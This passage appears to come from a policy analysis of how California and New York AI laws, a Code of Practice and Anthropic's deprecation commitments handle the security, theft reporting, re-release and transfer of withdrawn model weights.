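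California and New York include storage in their definition of catastrophic risk, and they require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure "unreleased model weights". That phrase probably covers a withdrawn model that had been available only through the company's servers. But theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report a theft until someone was hurt. The Code, by contrast, requires a report within five days.

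Anthropic hopes to make withdrawn models publicly available again at some point, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Under version 3.4 of its policy, an old model would not need an analysis at release, because it would not be significantly more capable than the models Anthropic had already analysed. The next Risk Report would cover it, up to six months later. But the model might return with tools that did not exist when it was last in use, and attackers would have had years to study its weaknesses. Under IEC 61508, putting old equipment back into a changed plant would require a new impact analysis.

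Anthropic's commitment also does not specify what happens to the weights if the company closes or sells them. New York's law requires a developer to renew its registration whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, so the state would learn who owned the model but not how the new owner planned to protect it.
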